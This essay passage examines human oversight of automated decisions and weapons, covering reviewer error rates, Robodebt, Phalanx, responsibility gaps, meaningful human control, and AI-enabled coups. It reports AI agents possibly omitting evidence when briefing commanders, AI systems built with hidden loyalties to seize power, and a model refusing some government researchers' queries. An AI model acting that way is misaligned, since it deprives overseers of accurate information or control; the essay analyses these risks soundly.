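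In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. That supports Rahwan's version of the argument from responsibility, provided the person has something to check the machine against. The students had reliable gauges, whereas the officer who reviewed Amato's debt had only the average.

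### What the combination achieves

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) brought much of this research together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people did alone, how an AI system did alone, and how the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that they could average results from very different tasks:

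| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 better |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 better |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | 0.54 worse |

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but they usually did not do better than the stronger of the two working alone. The combination did better when the people were stronger than the AI, perhaps because someone who is good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Combinations most clearly did worse than the stronger partner alone in tasks that involved a decision. They seemed to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind, too few to be sure.

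The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an office may not know in advance which is better. Most of the experiments were also short, so participants had little chance to learn a particular machine's faults. On the other hand, AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023. If they now outperform people at more tasks, a human reviewer is likely to make things worse in more situations.

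### When review reduces errors

An employer can work out whether a reviewer is helping from three quantities. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. In each case the machine is wrong with probability *e*, so the reviewer corrects an error in *e* × *h* of all cases. The machine is right in the remaining 1 − *e*, and the reviewer spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review reduces the number of errors if

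*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer corrects half of them. If she also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, she removes 50 errors and adds 45, leaving 5 fewer than the machine made alone. If she wrongly overturns 10 per cent, she adds 90, leaving 40 more than the machine made alone.

As the machine improves, the reviewer has to become much more careful about overruling it. The table assumes that she always catches half of its errors:

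| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Largest share of correct decisions she can spoil before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 33 per cent |
| 100 | 50 | 5.6 per cent |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 per cent |

A reviewer who overrules the machine at random spoils its correct decisions at the same rate as she corrects its errors, so *h* equals *f*. She does more harm than good whenever the machine is right more than half the time. This is why the finding about random overrides counts against most of the judges whom Angelova and her colleagues studied. The same reasoning explains why the older Centrelink procedure could work well, because the computer's flags were often wrong and an officer with a payslip would seldom cancel a genuine debt.

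The condition counts every error as equally bad, which may be unreasonable. If each error the reviewer corrects is *w* times as serious as each one she introduces, the left side becomes *e* × *h* × *w*. The reviewer who corrects 50 errors and introduces 90 is worth having if *w* is more than 1.8. A benefits office might well think that a false demand for $3,000 is more than 1.8 times as bad as a failure to recover the same sum from somebody who owes it.

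The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on what a correct decision is. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses an employment office whose managers choose an algorithm to pursue a social goal, such as reducing unemployment among women. Caseworkers, who see one jobseeker at a time, decide who gets training. They may undo the policy without knowing it, even if the office lets them change only a limited share of the algorithm's recommendations. The managers might see harm in changes that a caseworker considers corrections.

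Few organisations know *h* and *f*. They could estimate both by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, as the experimenters did, or by having a second team thoroughly investigate a random sample. Either method costs money and may reveal that an arrangement which reassures the public is useless.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who has run experiments on how people use risk scores, thinks governments have relied on human review without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some ban decisions made only by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement, as European data protection law does.

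Green first argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its results do not reliably help. His second argument is that promising an official the final say can legitimise the systems the promise is supposed to restrain. It makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be too inaccurate or too controversial. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official, much as aircraft makers can blame the pilot.

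He proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it relies on human oversight, it would have to provide evidence that the oversight works. The public could then examine these justifications, and a democratic body would have to approve them before the system went into use.

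Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer a partial reply by pointing out that a person may be in the loop for reasons other than accuracy. An official can explain a refusal, treat an applicant with respect or slow down a process that is moving too fast. None of this appears in *h* or *f*. But a government that keeps a reviewer for one of these reasons should say so, because the public will probably assume that the reviewer is there to catch mistakes.

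Another reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns a weak kind of review. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In the second, a person makes one real choice after the machine has done its work, and that choice is final. In the third, the machine and the person pass the problem back and forth, and the person's answers affect what the machine does next. They think the third has the most potential for safety, although it makes responsibility harder to assign. The old Centrelink procedure resembled the third, since the officer's enquiries produced new information before anyone calculated a debt. However, the mathematics does not measure how well people perform in any of these arrangements, and people can make mistakes at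 every exchange.

The same paper lists ways in which human review can fail, and many of them have little to do with the reviewer's ability. The reviewer may have too little time or power, see incomplete results, or face pressure from the workplace. These are institutional faults, so the list gives Green some support, even though the paper's authors are more hopeful about human involvement.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that debates about oversight usually concentrate on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person it affects, who should have room to understand and question the decision. An agency can easily abuse this idea. Under Robodebt, the agency gave recipients a chance to correct the computer instead of investigating, often wrote to them at the wrong address, and treated silence as agreement.

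Robodebt is also a difficulty for Green's proposal, because it shows that institutions can be as deferential as individual reviewers. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the Ombudsman and a Senate committee examined it, yet it continued for years after the committee criticised it. Green could answer that none of these bodies saw public evidence about averaging before the scheme started, and that the officials who wrote the Cabinet proposal evidently expected trouble if they mentioned averaging. That is a good answer, but it depends on someone being able to make officials tell the truth.

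The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reached conclusions fairly close to Green's. It recommended a clear way for affected people to seek review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with power to audit automated decisions, but it did not recommend that an officer decide every case. It also asked the benefits agency to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and to respond to what they reported. An officer who finds the same mistake in fifty files can then get the rule changed, which does more good than correcting only those files.

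Green's requirement would be unfair if it applied only to algorithms. Officials decided bail and benefits cases long before computers, usually without anyone measuring their errors. If an agency has to prove that a new system works, but doesn't have to prove anything about the people it would replace, it may keep a worse procedure because it is familiar. The Dane County researchers avoided this by evaluating the judges and the algorithm against the same outcomes.

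## Autonomous weapons and soldiers who can refuse

A government can't undo a mistaken attack the way it can refund money it has wrongly claimed. Even so, for more than forty years navies have used weapons that fire without anyone's approval, because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. Philosophers, campaigners and governments disagree about how much further to extend the use of such weapons. Some worry less about the machines making mistakes than about them carrying out orders to fire that a soldier could refuse.

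### How a weapon selects a target

The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. *Meaningful human command* (2023) adopts the same definition. Selecting a target need not take much intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, does it in five steps:

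1. A search radar measures the distance, direction and speed of objects around the ship.
2. A computer compares these measurements with limits that people set beforehand. An object counts as a threat if it is close, heading for the ship and about as fast as a missile.
3. A second radar tracks the most urgent threat, and the gun fires at least 50 rounds a second.
4. The radar also tracks the bullets. The computer works out how far they are missing by and corrects the aim.
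5. When the object no longer meets the limits, the gun stops and the computer turns to the next threat.

In automatic mode nobody has to approve any of this. The crew can order the gun to stop, so they are on the loop. But a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The crew's main decision is whether to switch on automatic mode, and they make it before they know what will appear.

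People can die whether a ship's automatic defenses are switched on or held on standby. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, was on standby. During a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell. Some of the bullets struck the bridge of another American ship and killed an officer.

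Fixed limits work fairly well at sea, where few harmless objects fly at a ship as fast as a missile, but they would work badly in a town, where a fighter and a civilian may look alike. Campaigners worry most about weapons that also move and search for targets. An early American design, LOCAAS, was a small flying bomb meant to search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

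Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. In his example nothing has malfunctioned. The machine's reason might be that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the people killed in it. We owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.
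2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, or if it has learned from experience to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the orders did not determine what the machine did. A commander who fires artillery accepts that some shells will go astray, but a shell does not choose its target.
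4. The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment requires suffering. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.
5. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that fall between a tool and a moral agent. He does not apply it to cruise missiles, and it would not apply to Phalanx, whose limits people chose. He compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, whom their officers do not fully control and whom we should not punish. An army could declare the commander responsible for what such a machine does, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same unfairness.

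He also doubted that human approval would last. Battles are getting faster, an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and a country that insists on approval may lose to one that does not.

Most replies to Sparrow focus on the commander. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in and around Uganda and forced them to fight. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed, although he did not control every shot. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is responsible for what follows. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that the commander chose to activate the machine and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also argues that our existing moral understanding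 of war is enough to assign blame.

These replies rebut the claim that nobody is responsible, but they change what the person is responsible for. A commander who knew a weapon made mistakes is guilty of recklessness at most, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners. If the weapon had passed every reasonable test, the commander may not even have been reckless.

Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame. An engineer who builds a bridge to the required standard is not at fault when a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it. A company that sells a malaria drug remains responsible for its side effects, but it may have done nothing wrong if hallucinations are no more common than the regulator allows, perhaps one patient in 1,000. They want governments to set similar standards for weapons, and think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes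 risk fairly.

But the patient gets protection from malaria in return for the risk, while a civilian in an enemy town benefits from the weapon only if it is less dangerous to her than the soldiers it replaces.

### Arkin's soldiers and Orwell's trousers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can wait to be shot at before it fires, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

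This is the argument from competence, used against keeping people, and it depends on whether anybody can build such a machine. Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising that a man is trying to surrender, or judging whether a military advantage justifies the likely civilian deaths. In a later article, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or in towns was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he also found that none of the criticisms he had reviewed up to that point proved that such weapons could never tell soldiers from civilians, or would be wrong in every limited role.

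Arkin is right to compare the machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones, but we want more from soldiers than obedience to the law. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to fire, and a machine that followed it perfectly might have done so. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that nobody can write down in advance everything that might count against killing a lawful target, so people's practical judgement remains valuable.

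The dignity objection applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, because a human being ought to make the decision to kill and bear responsibility for it. Sparrow similarly writes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin.

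However, soldiers already kill many people in war whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew that shells a map reference, for example, never sees its victims. A civilian who had to choose between a robot and a more dangerous platoon would probably choose the robot. The dignity objection is strongest where a soldier would otherwise have seen the target, as Orwell did, and had a chance to hold back. It is weaker in war than in court, because an enemy soldier in battle, unlike a defendant, is not owed a hearing.

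### "Meaningful" or "appropriate"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of a Geneva Convention protocol that requires states to review new weapons. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013), published in April, called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group also hosted the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that month. Britain had already promised that people would always control its weapons, so the important word was "meaningful". Article 36 (2015) explained that control had to amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

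Other people soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that "meaningful human control" could then mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions, or over each attack. The difference matters even for Phalanx, whose crew control the weapon because they can turn it off, but do not control each attack in any strong sense when it is in automatic mode.

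The United States uses a different phrase in a Defense Department directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that the earlier version allowed supervised weapons to select targets when defending bases and ships. That version required senior officials to approve most other lethal autonomous weapons but did not ban them.

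A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, hours before it finds a target, whereas Article 36 asks for control over the attack itself. Article 36 also wants a treaty, while the American phrase is department policy, which the department can change. Supporters of the American version can argue that it makes little sense to require the same control over every weapon, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than one that shoots people, but the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much supervision is enough.

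*Meaningful human command* proposes stricter requirements for judgements made before a weapon is used, drawing on an idea from medicine. Patients can write instructions for when they can no longer decide. Similarly, commanders would work with a weapon in training and trials, record in advance what it may do, and accept responsibility for the result. This would suit weapons that act too fast for a person to approve each action, provided the battle resembles the trials.

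### What the approving officer sees

A person may also approve every attack and still contribute very little. Before the approval, somebody has to combine drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports to work out who is where. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) expects agents built on large language models to take over much of this work.

Suppose a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. Older software could look only for what people had programmed or trained it to find. The agent can break the request into smaller tasks, send a drone for another look, decide which of two conflicting reports to trust, and use what it has stored from earlier missions. It can also decide whether to ask a person anything. The commander receives a conclusion and some supporting evidence, but may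 never learn what the agent left out.

Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell her that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but not that a video gives him an alibi, so she charges an innocent man. The charge needed her signature, but the mistake happened because of what the police withheld. Davidovic concludes that final approval by a person is "little more than window-dressing" when agents have done the earlier work.

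Commanders have always depended on intelligence officers, who also leave things out, but a commander can question an analyst and punish one who hides evidence. An AI agent's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, and Davidovic also argues that nobody could follow so much processing in real time without using another AI system. An officer who relies on an agent is in a similar position to the Centrelink official who reviewed Deanna Amato's debt with only the average income to go on.

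Davidovic's argument is partly a forecast. She found no public evidence that Lattice, a well-known system that the company Anduril sells for combining battlefield data, relies on such agents, but the American military promised in a strategy of January 2026 to develop agents for managing battles. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, some rules that are applied without a language model interpreting them, and limits on how far a person's judgement may be removed from the attack.

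### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts booby traps and some lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how a 2021 review conference failed to agree on a ban and sent the subject back to a group of experts. By December 2025 the experts' draft combined the terms preferred by each side, calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

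The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed for one, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

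A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. The Red Cross, which regretted the outcome in Geneva, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on the rest. Such a ban need not cover a gun that shoots down missiles.

Willing states could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto but would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the main producers.

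### Anthropic and the Department of War

While the diplomats argued over a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and planning. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) announced in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

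Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable for them and would endanger both troops and civilians. He offered to help improve it. Because he objected to the AI's unreliability rather than to the weapons in principle, better AI could remove his objection.

The department said it would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their products. In March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars Claude from work on its contracts. The government's case was partly about refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared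 that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one under another law, which covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought the department's concern was reasonable and arose from a contract dispute, not the company's public views. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge did not think the law covered a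 contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The department reasonably objects to letting a company decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The courts have to decide whether it could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work.

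### The parliament building in August 1991

A country is sometimes better off when its soldiers disobey. On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had President Mikhail Gorbachev detained at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow and announced that they had taken power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect it.

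The plotters planned an assault for the early hours of 21 August, to be led by Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Its officers thought they could take the building but that many people would die. Alpha and other units held back, and the assault never happened. Three protesters died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles elsewhere in the city. In the morning the defence minister began withdrawing the troops, and the coup collapsed.

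It is less certain that Alpha refused a direct order. Participants gave conflicting accounts afterwards, when they had good reason to appear to have sided with Yeltsin. The plotters had also hesitated.

The same unit had been less reluctant in January 1991, when it helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where 14 civilians died. Soviet leaders then denied ordering the attack, which probably made Alpha's men less willing to take such a risk again. In October 1993 Yeltsin, now in conflict with the parliament, ordered Alpha into the building it had spared. Its men objected at first, but after tanks had shelled the building they went in and persuaded the defenders to surrender.

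### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Like the miners' argument, theirs rests on people's ability to refuse. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to help, or at least not to resist. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might manage without them. A head of state might deploy military AI that was loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might build in a hidden loyalty, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves.

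Replacing many soldiers with copies of one program also removes their independence. Suppose a coup needs all 20 of its units, so that one refusal stops it. If each unit has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If 20 copies of one program replace them and all respond the same way, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

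Real soldiers are not independent, and one refusal is often not enough. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

Often almost no one refuses. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told nearly 500 men at Józefów, in occupied Poland, that those who did not feel able to shoot the town's Jews could step aside. About a dozen did at once, and more dropped out later, but the battalion still killed around 1,500 people. At My Lai in 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, although a few refused to fire and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to protect some of the survivors.

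Soldiers also carry out most coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Refusal can help a coup. In 1920, when rebel troops marched into Berlin, most of the German army's leaders declined to defend the elected government. A general strike and uncooperative civil servants defeated the rebels within days.

Soldiers' consciences are a poor safeguard against atrocities, especially when the victims are foreigners or a despised minority. They are probably a better one against coups, because a coup's outcome is uncertain and soldiers may have to fire on people like themselves. Davidson and his colleagues need to show only that plotters cannot be sure soldiers will obey, not that soldiers usually refuse. That doubt may stop some coups before they start, though nobody can count how many.

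A machine could in principle do better than the men at Józefów. If its designers made it refuse clearly unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, unaffected by fear of punishment or pressure from comrades. Davidson and his colleagues want AI developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to test for hidden loyalties. But someone must decide beforehand which orders count as unlawful, and in a coup each side usually claims to be the lawful government. Buyers also may not want a machine that can refuse. The American government has already treated a model's possible refusal as a reason to exclude its maker, which gives other suppliers a reason to sell models that follow orders.
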